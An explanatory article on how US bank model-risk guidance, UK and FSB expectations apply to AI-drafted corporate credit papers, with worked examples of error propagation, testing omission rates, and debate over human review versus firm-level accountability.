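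The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models, so a bank that set billions in limits with an untested model would be taking a legal risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 guide for examiners on credit scoring models.

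Generative AI and AI agents are outside the guidance because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's own governance should determine how to control them. Detailed rules might soon be out of date, which is a reasonable argument for waiting, but banks are already using these tools. In April the regulators planned to request information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have some tools for the meantime.

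### A score, a rule and a drafted paper

A bank that uses AI to prepare corporate limits may combine several kinds of software, and the guidance treats them differently:

| Part of the system | Example | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical score | The manufacturer has a 2% probability of default | Yes |
| Decision rule | No limit may exceed four times annual cash flow | Probably not |
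| AI-drafted paper | The committee should approve 8 million | No |

The decision rule is a borderline case. If somebody chose a multiple of four because it seemed prudent, it is a fixed rule with no theory behind it. If the bank derived the multiple from a statistical study of past losses, the rule has a theory behind it and might be covered, unless it is too simple to count as "complex". Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator, which replaced customers' rent with zero, would probably have fallen outside the definition.

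An error can pass through all three parts. Suppose a language model reads the manufacturer's accounts and counts the warehouse sale as regular cash flow. The score is then based on a cash flow of 2.4 million instead of the correct 1.8 million, and comes out too favourable. The rule allows up to 9.6 million when it should allow only 7.2 million. The draft then reports that the firm scores well and that its request is within the cap. An expert who validated the score alone might find nothing wrong, because the estimate would be right for a firm whose regular cash flow really was 2.4 million.

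Under the guidance, however, a model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs and how the bank uses its output. Banks should also consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data. Someone validating the score could therefore reasonably ask to test the language model that supplies its figures, even though the guidance doesn't cover that model on its own. A bank that validates only what is clearly in scope could follow the guidance and still miss the error.

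The drafting tool needs its own test. The bank could take old files, list the facts that mattered to each decision, and count how many appear in new drafts. Even if the tool included all of 100 such facts, its true omission rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 46% of papers with 20 important facts would leave out at least one. A reassuring test would need many hundreds of facts, which is practical for a bank that produces thousands of papers a year.

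British banks can't set generative AI aside so easily. The Prudential Regulation Authority sets out its own expectations for models in SS1/23. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of an advisory group discussed how these expectations apply to generative models, their instructions and the systems that look up documents for them. At the earlier roundtables, several firms doubted that they could keep validating models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. That approach suits the manufacturer's case, where the fault lies in how the parts work together.

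### Accountability or a person in every decision

Some regulators doubt that people can check everything AI does. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to keep somebody accountable for the whole process, including the tools, tests and results.

In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that relying on a person to check all of an AI agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability may be needed. Breeden was talking about agents that trade or make payments, which act far faster than a credit committee. A 2024 speech by Breeden did mention credit risk assessment, but it left open where AI could decide alone and where a person should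 be involved, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*.

In corporate lending, the argument for automation is strong for preparing a credit paper but weak for the final decision. An agent might take 400 steps to prepare one paper, such as finding a document or copying a figure. Checking each step for a minute would take nearly seven hours, in which time an analyst could do much of the work. Final decisions are few, and each involves a lot of money. Suppose five people each spend an hour on the manufacturer's request, at 100 an hour each, for a total of 500. If the firm defaulted owing 8 million and the bank lost 75% of it, the loss would be 6 million. The meeting would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss in 12,000 requests, provided the committee didn't also turn away many sound borrowers.

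The FSB's consultation report of June 2026 allows both approaches. It lists human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed. Others include intervening only when necessary, deciding how much freedom an AI system has, and being able to shut it down. In every form, overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The FSB also wants banks to check whether overseers are effective, reward good oversight decisions and analyse overrides for patterns. Its final report followed in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).

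The finance industry largely welcomed the flexibility. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB to avoid suggesting that every use of AI needs human oversight. GFMA (2026) argued that automated checks and independent testing may work better than manual review for low-risk uses and "internal productivity" tools. It also wanted clear accountability "at the firm level".

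The difficulty is deciding which tools are low-risk. A missing sentence in one AI-drafted credit paper could cost a bank millions, yet the bank could easily classify the drafting software as a productivity tool because no customer sees it and a committee makes the decision. Classifying the tool by the size of the limits it influences would be safer. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, similarly argues that banks should consider the consequences of errors and who can intervene, as well as what an agent can do.

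Accountability "at the firm level" is also vague, because it leaves open who has to do the work and answer for it. The United Kingdom makes named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. Even there, BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) sees an accountability gap, and he complains that the conduct regulator's recent findings on good practice in AI reveal little about what it expects.

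A manager may also be accountable for a system without understanding it. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England said in evidence to the House of Commons that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the complexities of the models their firms used. A senior manager needs to know what the tests covered and when to stop the system, but not every detail. In the survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 42% of banks had no defined way to switch off an AI model that crossed its set boundaries.

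Accountability also works slowly in corporate lending. If the manufacturer defaults three years after the committee raised its limit, the manager responsible for the drafting tool may have left. A bank that waits for losses before holding people to account will therefore act too late to change how they manage the system. It could instead judge the manager each year on how many important facts the drafts omitted in tests and how quickly staff corrected the faults they found.
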